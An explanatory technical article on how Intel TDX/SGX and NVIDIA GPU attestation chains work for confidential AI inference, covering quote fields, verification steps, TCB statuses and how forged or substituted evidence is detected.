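# Trusting Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation chains for AI inference, and what happens when an enclave is broken

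## What hardware attestation promises about AI inference

In remote attestation, a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. Some AI companies use it for inference, which is running a trained model on a user's input to produce an answer. Their servers typically pair an Intel processor with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a language model's arithmetic. Both vendors' chips can isolate part of the machine from its owner and sign a statement about what runs there. A client program checks that statement before it sends a prompt. Companies sell this as confidential inference or private inference.

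### A prompt on somebody else's machine

Chatbot questions usually go to a computer that somebody else owns. Ordinary web encryption protects them in transit, but it ends at the server, where the operator can read everything. Even if the operator means no harm, a logging tool can record the same text, and an intruder with administrator rights can read it.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, starts from the difficulty that inference needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. It describes three parties. The user wants to hide the prompts and answers from the other two, and the model's owner wants to hide the weights from the other two. The company that runs the machine wants to be able to show both of them that it cannot see the prompts, the answers or the weights.

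OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) commits the company to keeping neither the prompts nor the responses of eligible customers after processing a request. Customers have to trust this promise, because the responses they receive would be the same if the company kept copies. Homomorphic encryption could address this by letting a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but it is currently far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper proposing an open design for confidential inference, cites a homomorphic encryption system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second.

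Hardware protection adds much less overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same Intel and NVIDIA machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3% in well-configured systems. With stock software the loss was 30 to 40%, mostly for avoidable reasons. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only the slowdown. On this evidence, speed is no longer much of an objection to hardware protection, and the main question is whether it is secure.

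### The terms

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read or change. An enclave, as in Intel's older SGX technology, is a TEE that holds part of one program, though people in the field also use the word loosely for any TEE. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), as in Intel's newer TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several virtual machines may share a physical server, under the control of a program called the hypervisor. Confidential VMs suit AI services because existing AI software runs in them with few changes. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that they also include an entire operating system in the TEE, which gives an attacker more to attack.

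When software loads into a TEE, the hardware or its firmware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration. Changing even one character of the code changes the measurement. The measurement is of little use to a remote client until a trustworthy party signs it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone who has the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly that message. To know whose key it is, they need a certificate, which is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. Whoever signed the certificate needs one too, and so on up to a root certificate, which the client's software has to accept in advance. The attestation chain is the sequence from a vendor's root certificate down to the key that signs the measurement. Intel runs one chain for its processors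 and NVIDIA runs another for its GPUs.

Intel's signed statement is called a quote. It contains the measurements and a small field of data chosen by the software inside the TEE. NVIDIA's equivalent is the GPU attestation report. The verifier is the party or software that checks a quote or report against the certificates, the vendor's lists of withdrawn keys, and reference values, which are the published measurements that the hardware should report.

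Reference values deserve some suspicion, because a measurement is only a string of digits. If the operator publishes the digits and nobody else can reproduce them, a match proves only that the machine runs whatever the operator chose to measure. The usual remedy is a reproducible build, in which the operator publishes the source code and exact build recipe so that outsiders can compile the code and compare the result bit for bit. *OpenPcc* surveyed six earlier designs and found none that let an outsider do this for a complete working service.

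### One request from start to finish

Details differ between services, but a request to an Intel and NVIDIA machine goes roughly as follows.

1. The client picks a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the service. Evidence that contains the nonce cannot be a recording of some earlier exchange.
2. The serving program inside the confidential VM has a pair of encryption keys, and the private one never leaves the VM. The program hashes the public key together with the nonce and places the result in the free field of a quote.
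3. Intel's attestation software on the machine returns the signed quote. The program also asks the GPU for a report containing the nonce, and the GPU signs measurements of its own firmware and settings.
4. The service sends the quote, the GPU report, the certificates and the public key to the client.
5. The client follows both sets of signatures up to the Intel and NVIDIA roots, compares the measurements with the reference values, and looks for its nonce. It then recomputes the hash in the free field to confirm that the quote names the public key it has just received.
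6. If every check passes, the client encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Gateways and load balancers along the way handle only scrambled data.
7. The confidential VM decrypts the prompt and passes it to the GPU over a second encrypted link. The model runs, and the VM encrypts the answer for the client.

Step 5 is the most important. If the client checked the measurements but ignored the key, the operator could show it a genuine quote from a compliant machine and receive the prompt on a different, unprotected one. The key cryptographically links the evidence to the connection, which is called binding.

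*OpenPcc*, whose prototype serves a small Llama model on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, changes the procedure to make it faster. A separate verification service checks the processor's and the GPU's evidence together and signs a single token that covers both and includes the machine's public key. A gateway stores the token and gives it to each client, which checks the token's signature, its claims and the key. With reasonable storage times, attestation adds a few milliseconds per request. However, the client must also trust the verification service's signature, and a stored token describes the machine as it was when the service issued it, which may have been some time ago.

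The model's owner can also use attestation. In the reference design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the weights are encrypted in ordinary storage and a key server holds the decryption key. The TEE sends the key server an attestation document containing a newly generated public key. The server checks the document and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only that TEE can use it. Both the user's client and the owner's key server therefore rely on attestation, and an attacker with convincing forged evidence could trick the client into revealing prompts or the key server into releasing the key to the model's weights.

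### Confidentiality and correctness

Attested inference makes two promises, which rest on the same evidence but can fail separately.

Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can read the prompts, the answers or the model weights. It depends on the isolation holding and on what the measured code does with the data. The hardware will sign the measurement of a program that writes every prompt to an outside log, as it would for any other program, so somebody has to read the code behind the reference value to check that it doesn't leak data.

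Correctness, which security papers call integrity, means that the named model and code produced the answer from the given input. A customer who pays for a large model wants to know that the operator has not substituted a smaller, cheaper one or edited the answer. The attestation evidence often establishes less about this than it appears to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader, used for many models, which takes in the weights after it starts. A genuine quote then identifies the loader, but it identifies the model only if the measured code or configuration also includes a hash of the weights and the loader rejects any others.

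Neither promise covers availability, since the operator can always unplug the machine, drop requests or slow them down. Nor do they cover the quality of the model. Attestation can establish which weights produced an answer, but not whether the answer is true. *OpenPcc* also leaves out poisoned data, as well as prompt injection and jailbreaking, in which crafted text makes a model misbehave. Who sent a request, and when, can leak even if the text does not, so the *OpenPcc* design adds an outside relay to hide the client's network address.

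Attested code can also contain vulnerabilities, and its measurement will still match. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) recounts how an attacker used such a vulnerability to run malicious code at the provider NEAR AI in November 2026.

### Who the attacker is

The standard threat model assumes that an attacker has extensive control over software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system and hypervisor, which can read all of memory on an ordinary server. *OpenPcc* likewise assumes a malicious cloud company and a malicious service administrator with privileged access to the whole infrastructure. To protect against these attackers, the processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the host never receives.

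The vendors place physical attacks wholly or partly out of scope, so they may never have claimed to stop an attacker who opens the case and attaches equipment to the memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definition the white paper adopts, says only that the technology "aims to reduce the ability" of a platform's owner or operator to access data and code. Asad and Grunseid go further and list a person with physical access among those the hardware shuts out, but they did not test this.

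The exclusion of physical attacks matters because in confidential inference the operator, or a data centre it hires, generally has physical control of the machine, and the operator is the party the client is trying not to trust. Owners of valuable models have a similar worry. According to the white paper, RAND recommends TEEs for weights that capable states might try to steal, and requires that those TEEs include protection against physical attack. A product that excludes such attacks seems unable to meet this requirement by itself. Guards, cameras and locked racks have to provide the missing protection, and a quote contains no measurement of them.

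Pattern Labs and Anthropic also make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the hardware's signing key has not leaked. This is reasonable for a cloud company that designs its own security chips, but odd for a small firm that rents Intel and NVIDIA machines, because the firm did not make the keys and cannot inspect them. Yet everything above depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracts a signing key that the vendor still vouches for can sign any measurement they like on a machine with no protection, and the signature check in step 5 will pass.

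### Who offers attested inference

The largest deployments belong to companies that process their own users' data. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles the heavier requests from Apple devices, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Apple runs the service, but it also builds the chips and runs the certificate authority, and *OpenPcc* objects that a client who distrusts Apple gains little from Apple's signature. It makes the same objection to Google's Private AI Compute, although its own comparison table gives Google full marks for separating these roles. Intel and NVIDIA hardware separates them, at least when another company runs the service.

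Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but no product. A white paper from June 2025, written with the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out general principles. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how Anthropic might apply them to Claude. A small trusted loader would be the only component with access to decrypted data, and it would accept only programs that Anthropic's build server had signed after review by several engineers. Anthropic calls this a sketch of early research. It also says that sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an AI accelerator was not yet well established, so for the time being it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. This is weaker than the standard threat model, in which the hypervisor is untrusted.

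On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts and responses inside isolated hardware, which OpenAI describes as "attested confidential environments". It also reports that the product page lists the feature as an alpha and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. A companion system is meant to look for misuse without storing customers' data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support such safety checks as well as privacy.

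For now, the firms that sell attested inference to the public are mostly small. Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use TEEs to distinguish themselves. Phala sells only attested inference, and treats attestation as evidence that it keeps its promise not to retain data. Venice is partly a reseller that passes encrypted prompts to protected machines run by others. Phala's *Private Inference* page offers an attestation report for the gateway and a signed receipt for each request, and lists other attested providers, including Tinfoil, Privatemode, Fortanix and Chutes. The volumes are modest by industry standards. OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day out of roughly 25 trillion, until it cut Phala off in November 2026 after a breach.

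## How Intel's chain turns a processor key into a signed quote

A client of an inference service on Intel hardware receives a quote signed with a key that a small program on the server generated and that Intel has never seen. The client can accept this key because the processor's own key certifies it, and Intel has certified the processor's key.

### From the fuses to Intel's root certificate

Intel burns a secret number into fuses inside each processor during manufacture. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation*, part of the manual for a secure-computing product, calls this number the root provisioning key and adds that Intel knows it too. No software can read the number directly, but an enclave can run an instruction called EGETKEY, which combines the number with details of the enclave and returns a key. Those details include who signed the enclave's code, so enclaves from different signers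 get different keys from the same processor.

Intel's provisioning certification enclave (PCE) uses this instruction to derive the provisioning certification key (PCK), and according to Sharemind no other enclave can derive it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the key also depends on the state of the trusted computing base (TCB), which comprises the microcode, firmware and Intel enclaves that the protection relies on. Each part has a security version number, which Intel raises when it fixes a flaw. An updated processor derives a new PCK, and Intel issues a new certificate listing the new version numbers. A processor with old microcode cannot derive the new key, so its owner cannot pass it off as updated.

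Another Intel program, the quoting enclave, signs quotes with a key pair that it generates itself, called the attestation key, rather than with the PCK. Intel's *Appraisal Engine Developer Guide for Linux OS* describes how this key gets its certificate. The quoting enclave creates an SGX report containing a hash of the public key and sends the report and the public key to the PCE. The PCE confirms that the report came from an enclave on the same machine, then signs the report with the PCK. The signed report also identifies the quoting enclave's code, so a verifier can reject an attestation key that another program generated.

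The remaining links are ordinary certificates in the format websites use. Intel signs each PCK certificate with an intermediate key and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. The processors in a multiprocessor server share one set of platform root keys. The owner must register those keys with Intel, through a service described in Intel's *Services to Meet Today's Heightened Security Demands*, before Intel can certify the machine as a whole.

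| Key | Who or what holds it | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root key | Intel | Intermediate certificates |
| Intermediate (processor or platform) key | Intel | PCK certificates |
| PCK | The PCE on the server | The report containing the attestation key's hash |
| Attestation key | The quoting enclave on the server | Quotes |

The two lower keys exist on hardware the operator may physically control. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a PCK from such hardware and used it to certify their own attestation keys.

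### How a confidential VM gets its quote

TDX calls a confidential VM a trust domain, or TD, which is why many of its field names start with "TD". The TDX module, Intel software that runs in its own processor mode, sits between the hypervisor and these VMs. The hypervisor still schedules the VMs and gives them memory, but it must go through the module for anything that touches their protected state.

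To start a confidential VM, the hypervisor gives the module the first pages of memory, which the module hashes into a measurement called MRTD. When the hypervisor signals that the initial memory is complete, the module freezes MRTD and lets the VM run. At this point the VM usually contains only its virtual firmware, the program that will load an operating system. MRTD therefore identifies the firmware, but not the operating system or the AI software.

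Four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover what loads afterwards. They start at zero. Software inside the VM cannot write a value into them, but it can extend them with the hash of whatever it is about to load:

new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new hash)

The final value depends on every hash and on their order. A malicious program that starts late can add entries, but it cannot remove the record of its own loading. Rezabek and colleagues write that RTMR0 usually covers the firmware's data and configuration, RTMR1 the kernel and its boot settings, and RTMR2 the applications. They list RTMR3 as reserved, which makes it a natural place for an inference program to record a hash of the model's weights before it answers any request. This would help because a quote often identifies the loader but not the model.

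These registers are only as reliable as the code that fills them. Altered firmware could load a different kernel but still record the expected kernel's hash in RTMR1. The alteration would change MRTD, though, so a client has to check MRTD as well as the registers.

To get a quote, the serving program passes 64 bytes of arbitrary data to the TDX module. The module assembles a report containing those bytes, the measurements and the VM's settings. The processor adds an authentication code, a checksum computed with a secret that never leaves the chip. Only the same machine can check this code, so a remote client can't verify the report directly.

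The host then passes the report from the VM to the quoting enclave. The host could drop the report, but any change to it would invalidate the code. The quoting enclave has the processor check the code, then signs the report's contents with the attestation key. The result is the quote, which anyone with Intel's certificates can check.

The quoting enclave and the PCE are both SGX enclaves. An Intel slide (2024) describes TDX's remote attestation as "Leveraging SGX attestation", and Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023) at IBM Research list SGX as a building block of TDX, along with Intel's virtualization and memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX and TDX attestation both rely on the same PCE. A company that runs its models only in TDX therefore still depends on SGX. If an attacker breaks SGX and can read the PCE's memory, TDX quotes can no longer be trusted, even if TDX still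 isolates each VM.

### The fields that matter for inference

Most of a TDX quote's body is a copy of the local report. A client of an AI service needs these parts of it:

| Field | Contents | Use to the client |
|---|---|---|
| TEE TCB SVN | Security version numbers of the TDX module and related parts | Shows whether the machine has Intel's fixes |
| MRSEAM | Measurement of the TDX module | Identifies the software that isolates the VM |
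| TDATTRIBUTES | The VM's security settings, including a debug switch | With debugging on, the host can read the VM's memory |
| MRTD | Hash of the VM's initial contents | Identifies the virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Running hashes of what loaded later | Identify the kernel, the serving program and, if the program records them, the weights |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes chosen by software in the VM | Links the quote to the client's nonce and the service's encryption key |

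The debug switch has no effect on the signature, so a VM running the approved firmware and software in debug mode still gets a genuine quote, even though the host can read its memory.

REPORTDATA has room for one 64-byte hash or two 32-byte ones. The hardware doesn't interpret the field, so the client and the service have to agree in advance on what it contains and in what order.

The accompanying PCK certificate ties the quote to an individual processor or platform, and Rezabek and colleagues note that a platform identifier, the PPID, is unique to the processor. A client can therefore tell that two quotes came from the same machine, but not where that machine is, because neither the certificate nor the quote contains a location.

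### Checking a quote

A verifier needs current data from Intel as well as the quote. Intel's provisioning certification service supplies this data, which consists of PCK certificates, revocation lists, TCB information and the expected identity of the quoting enclave. Data centres often keep copies on their own caching servers. Intel signs the data, so whoever runs the cache cannot alter it undetected, and expiry dates limit how long they can serve an old copy.

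The procedure runs as follows, though software libraries differ in the order.

1. **Intel's data.** Check Intel's signatures on the TCB information, the quoting enclave identity and the revocation lists, and check that none of them has expired.
2. **Certificates.** Follow the PCK certificate up through the intermediate certificate to the Intel root that the verifier already holds. Reject the quote if a revocation list includes any certificate on the way.
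3. **The quoting enclave's report.** Use the public PCK to check the signature on this report.
4. **The attestation key.** Hash the attestation public key supplied with the quote, along with any extra data the enclave included, and compare the result with the hash in the quoting enclave's report.
5. **The quoting enclave's identity.** Compare the signer, product number and version in that report with the identity that Intel publishes.
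6. **The quote's signature.** Use the attestation public key to check the signature over the quote's header and body.
7. **TCB status.** Compare the version numbers in the PCK certificate and the quote with Intel's TCB information, and read off the status.
8. **Settings and measurements.** Confirm that debugging is off, and compare MRTD and the RTMRs with the reference values for the service.
9. **The caller's data.** Recompute the hash expected in REPORTDATA from the nonce and the service's public key, and compare.

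Intel's *ECDSA Quote Library API* documents a library for verifying quotes, which handles steps 1 to 7. The last two steps depend on the service, so the client's own software has to perform or delegate them. A developer who stops when the library returns a good result knows only that a genuine TDX machine somewhere produced the quote, and that machine could be running any software.

According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel's library could return an incomplete list of the security advisories affecting a platform, although the status was accurate. Version 1.24, released in late 2025, fixes this. An August advisory (Intel, 2026) describes a medium-severity flaw in which the library returned too little detail for customers to check a platform's security.

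### What the TCB statuses mean

The TCB information for each processor model is a list of levels, newest first. Each level sets a minimum version number for every component. The verifier goes down the list and stops at the first level whose minimums the machine meets in full, so one outdated component is enough to place the machine at an older level. The machine then gets the status Intel has assigned to the level it matched.

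- **UpToDate** means that the machine has every fix that this edition of Intel's data requires.
- **SWHardeningNeeded** means that the platform is current, but some flaw remains that the software inside the TEE may have to work around.
- **ConfigurationNeeded** means that the platform is current, but a setting may leave it exposed. A typical case is hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core.
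- **OutOfDate** means that the machine lacks at least one required fix.
- **Revoked** means that Intel no longer considers platforms at this level trustworthy.

Intel also uses combined labels, such as OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded. The client decides which labels to accept. According to Intel's guidance, developers generally require an up-to-date result, but their needs may vary with their tolerance for risk. Intel's optional appraisal software lets them write down such a policy. For private prompts, it is hard to see why a client should accept OutOfDate except during a short, announced upgrade.

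A machine rated UpToDate can still have publicly known flaws, because Intel publishes two editions of the data. When Intel discloses a set of flaws, it immediately offers an "early" edition that requires the fixes. The standard edition, which a verifier gets by default, doesn't require them until 12 months later, which gives operators time to update.

The *Platform Security Guidance* covers flaws, disclosed by Intel on 10 February 2026, that allowed out-of-bounds reads and writes in TDX. On fifth-generation Xeon processors, fixing them requires version 1.5.24 of the TDX module, while the fixes disclosed in August 2025 require only version 1.5.16. The default data will not require the February fixes until 10 February 2027. So in December 2026, a machine with current microcode and module 1.5.16 should be rated UpToDate by default and OutOfDate under the early edition. A client can request the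 early edition, but it will then reject some operators who are still within Intel's timetable.

Even the early edition covers only flaws that Intel has decided to fix. Chuang and colleagues took their PCK from a machine with UpToDate status.

### A quote that passes and a quote that fails

Suppose an inference service publishes reference values that begin 4f1a for MRTD, 90c2 for RTMR1 and b7e3 for RTMR2. Each full value is 96 hexadecimal digits long. The client sends a nonce. The serving program hashes its public key together with the nonce and puts the result, which begins d25e, in REPORTDATA.

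The client receives the quote and checks it. Intel's data is current, the certificates lead to Intel's root, and the PCK's signature on the quoting enclave's report is valid. The attestation key matches the hash in that report, the quoting enclave matches the identity Intel publishes, and the signature on the quote is valid. The status is UpToDate, debugging is off, and the measurements match. The client computes its own hash of the public key and nonce, gets d25e, and encrypts its prompt with that key.

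Suppose the operator wants to read the prompt. It intercepts the quote, replaces the service's public key with its own, and changes REPORTDATA to the hash of its own key and the client's nonce, which begins 61f0. Steps 1 to 5 still pass, because the operator has not changed the certificates or the quoting enclave's report. Step 6 fails, because the signature covers the old REPORTDATA. A client that skipped step 6 would find the hash it expects in step 9 and encrypt its prompt to the operator's key.

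The operator could generate its own attestation key and re-sign the altered quote with it. Step 6 would then pass, but step 4 would fail because the quoting enclave's report contains the hash of the original key. If the operator wrote a new report to match, step 3 would fail because the report would have no PCK signature. If the operator signed the new report with an invented PCK, step 2 would fail because Intel never certified that key. If the operator had a real PCK, all of these steps would pass.

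If the operator boots the VM with a serving program that logs every prompt, the quoting enclave still signs the resulting measurements as usual. Steps 1 to 7 pass because nothing is forged, but step 8 fails because RTMR2 begins with 5d08 instead of the b7e3 the client expects.

### From EPID to DCAP

Intel's first attestation system for SGX used a group signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). Each processor in a group had its own private key, but the group shared one public key. A valid signature proved that a genuine processor in the group had made it, without showing which one. To check a quote, a verifier sent it to Intel's online service, which returned a signed result.

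This suited personal computers, whose owners had reason not to want a permanent identifier in every signature, but it worked badly for data centres because each verification required Intel's participation. Intel designed the present system, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), so that third parties could run attestation themselves. DCAP uses ECDSA, a common signature algorithm, and gives each platform its own certificates, so a verifier can download Intel's data and then verify quotes on its own computers. DCAP also depends on a feature that, according to Intel, lets the platform's owner decide which enclaves may launch, a decision Intel previously made.

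The change removed the group's anonymity. This is probably an advantage for a public AI service, since a client who can recognise a machine can also refuse to use it. TDX has only ever used the ECDSA scheme, and Intel has since removed EPID attestation from its SGX software. The nine steps above are the DCAP procedure.

### Intel's plans for SGX and TDX

On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that it would drop SGX from its server processors after the coming Diamond Rapids generation and concentrate on TDX. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that support for existing SGX machines will continue into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, attributes the change mainly to the work SGX requires of developers, who have to divide their programs into protected and unprotected parts.

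Until now, SGX enclaves have generated TDX quotes, so Xeons without SGX will need another protected place to do the jobs of the PCE and the quoting enclave. Antipov reports that Intel is improving its attestation mechanisms. Whatever the replacement is, developers will probably have to revise steps 3 to 5 of the verification procedure, and clients are likely to encounter both kinds of machine for some years.

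Intel is also working on post-quantum cryptography for TDX, according to Antipov. The current chain's ECDSA signatures are an obvious candidate for replacement, because a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge them. Replacing them is less urgent than upgrading the encryption of prompts, since an eavesdropper can record encrypted prompts today and decrypt them years later, while a forger has to produce a quote before the client checks it.

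The remaining item is trusted input and output, which Intel calls TDX Connect. It extends the protected area from the processor to attached devices such as AI accelerators. Intel says that its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect and that NVIDIA planned to support the same approach on its Blackwell GPUs. Antipov adds that the two companies are coordinating their hardware protections for large language models. A TDX quote covers only Intel's side of such a machine, so the GPU needs its own evidence.

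## How NVIDIA's chain vouches for a GPU

An NVIDIA GPU signs its attestation report with a key it derives inside the chip, and a series of certificates connects that key to NVIDIA's root. The report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the model, the serving program or even NVIDIA's driver, so a client has to look for those in the Intel quote.

### What confidential mode does

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper data-centre GPUs, which include the H100, and continued it in the next generation, Blackwell. The machine's operator turns it on with a setting that takes effect when the GPU resets. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), explains that the reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it, so the next user cannot recover the last user's data.

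The GPU then sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. Weights, prompts and intermediate results sit there unencrypted, so the GPU can work on them at full speed. Once a compute engine has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from using any other memory. Programs can move data out only through the copy engines, which encrypt it on the way.

A firewall on the PCIe link, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards, keeps the host out of the protected region. It also hides most of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status. On an ordinary GPU, an administrator can read and change both. Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what the GPU is doing.

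The processor does not let the GPU read the confidential VM's private memory. Data therefore passes through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that the host can read. To send a prompt to the GPU, NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts it and copies the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers come back the same way. The encryption, AES-GCM, adds a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also keep a message counter, so the host cannot replay an old message.

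The keys come from a secret that the driver and the GPU agree on when the driver loads. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM Research and Ohio State University (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), found that an H100 derives 32 keys for its eight copy engines and another 12 for its control and security processors. The VM holds the same keys, so an attacker who breaks into it can read whatever it exchanges with the GPU. This is why Intel (2026) warns, in the documentation for its Trust Authority verification service, that a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own.

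NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's own memory. The memory chips share a package with the processor, and Nertney considers them safe from common physical tools such as interposers, small boards that tap a connection. More sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has external memory and, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), encrypts the traffic to it.

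Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, one VM receives all eight GPUs in a server, and the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance. A client whose model is spread over eight H100s therefore relies on nobody tapping the connections inside the server. Blackwell encrypts these links, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

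Blackwell GPUs can also skip the staging buffer if the processor supports direct encrypted transfers, for example through Intel's TDX Connect. However, Gu and colleagues report that both generations still used the buffer with release 590 of NVIDIA's driver. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack, which contains 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. A client of such a machine would presumably not need an Intel quote.

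### From the fused key to NVIDIA's root

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses in each GPU. Nertney writes that the company keeps the public key and destroys every other copy of the private one. Outsiders cannot confirm that NVIDIA destroys the copies, but if it does, an intruder at NVIDIA could not steal the identity keys of GPUs already in use. Intel, by contrast, keeps its own copy of each processor's root provisioning key.

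The GPU signs reports with an attestation key that is separate from its identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so a given chip produces the same key every time unless its firmware changes. The identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, and that certificate includes an identifier for the firmware.

Gu and colleagues obtained the certificates by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. An H100's chain has five:

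| Certificate | Key it certifies | Signed with |
|---|---|---|
| Root | NVIDIA's device identity root key | The root key itself |
| GPU model | The key for this family of chips | The root key |
| Provisioning | The key that certifies individual chips | The GPU model key |
| Device identity | The key fused into this GPU | The provisioning key |
| Attestation | The key derived for this GPU and its firmware | The device identity key |

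Gu and colleagues conclude from NVIDIA's patents that only SEC2, a security processor on the GPU, can use the identity key. The enclave that uses Intel's equivalent key, the PCK, runs on the server's main processor and keeps its data in main memory.

### What the report measures

The GPU has room for 64 measurement records. They contain hashes of firmware and of selected registers, including those that show whether confidential mode is fully set up. Measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so NVIDIA measures only what it considers important for security. Some records log security events or settings and have no single correct value. As with Intel's RTMRs, firmware can extend a record but not overwrite it.

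The records called "driver" measurements have a misleading name. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer describes loading a modified NVIDIA kernel driver they had compiled and being surprised that the GPU still passed verification. A reply explains that these measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver itself.

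This matters because the driver negotiates the secret from which all the session keys are derived, so a malicious driver could leak the keys to the host while the GPU still produced a valid report. The client must therefore check that the Intel quote covers the driver, for example through a measurement of the VM's whole disk image. The GPU's records also lack a hash of the model's weights, so the report cannot show which model produced an answer.

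### Checking a report

The verifier needs revocation data and two reference integrity manifests (RIMs) from NVIDIA, in addition to the root certificate. NVIDIA supplies the revocation data through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check whether an issuer has withdrawn a certificate. The RIMs are signed files that list the measurements a GPU should report. NVIDIA publishes one for each driver release and one for each version of the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card.

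NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the result of each check that a verifier reports. In order, the checks are roughly these:

1. Send the GPU a new nonce and collect its report and certificates.
2. Follow the certificates up to NVIDIA's root, and compare the firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the one in the report.
3. Ask the OCSP service about the certificates. It gives a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown for each.
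4. Check the report's signature with the public attestation key, and look for the nonce.
5. Read the driver and VBIOS versions, and fetch the RIM for each.
6. Check the RIMs' signatures, certificates, revocation status and version numbers.
7. Compare the GPU's measurements with the values in the RIMs.
8. Confirm that secure boot is on and debugging is off.

Revocation is especially important because the certificates for a GPU's attestation report may never expire in practice. A sample result in Intel's documentation gives their expiry date as 31 December 9999. If someone extracts a GPU's key, the verifier will keep accepting reports signed with it until NVIDIA revokes a certificate. Even then, the verifier might accept them for up to another day, because it could reuse an earlier OCSP response, and the sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for a day.

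In steps 5 to 7, the verifier fetches the RIMs for whatever versions the GPU reports, so old firmware can match an old RIM. NVIDIA can revoke a RIM, but its claims include no equivalent of Intel's OutOfDate status. A client that wants recent security fixes should therefore set its own minimum driver and VBIOS versions.

A working GPU doesn't prove that anyone ran these checks. In full confidential mode, the driver blocks work until software in the VM sets a "ready" switch. NVIDIA's tools set it after a successful attestation, but a user can set it by hand. In the developer mode, which re-enables the performance counters, the switch is already on when the GPU starts. According to the release notes, attestation fails in this mode, but the failure is only noticed if someone runs attestation.

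### The remote service and the local verifier

The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) runs on NVIDIA's servers and performs the checks. The client or the VM sends it the report, certificates and nonce, and NRAS returns a signed token with the results. Whoever receives the token checks its signature against a public key that NVIDIA publishes.

According to Nertney's description, NRAS rejects a nonce it has already processed for the same GPU, but each server instance tracks only the nonces it has handled itself. The recipient should therefore still check that the token contains its own nonce. Nertney also describes a policy under which NRAS can approve a report despite known mismatches in the measurements, so it is safer to read the token's measurement result as well as its overall verdict.

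The local verifier is an open-source program, usually run inside the confidential VM, that makes the comparison itself. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it still gets RIMs and OCSP responses from NVIDIA's cloud. For sites without internet access, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, which stores copies of this data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Nertney warns that local revocation data can be out of date.

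A remote client gains little from a local verifier that reports only to the VM whether the GPU passed. The client has to either use the Intel quote to confirm that the VM runs the real verifier and acts on its result, or get the GPU's report and check it independently.

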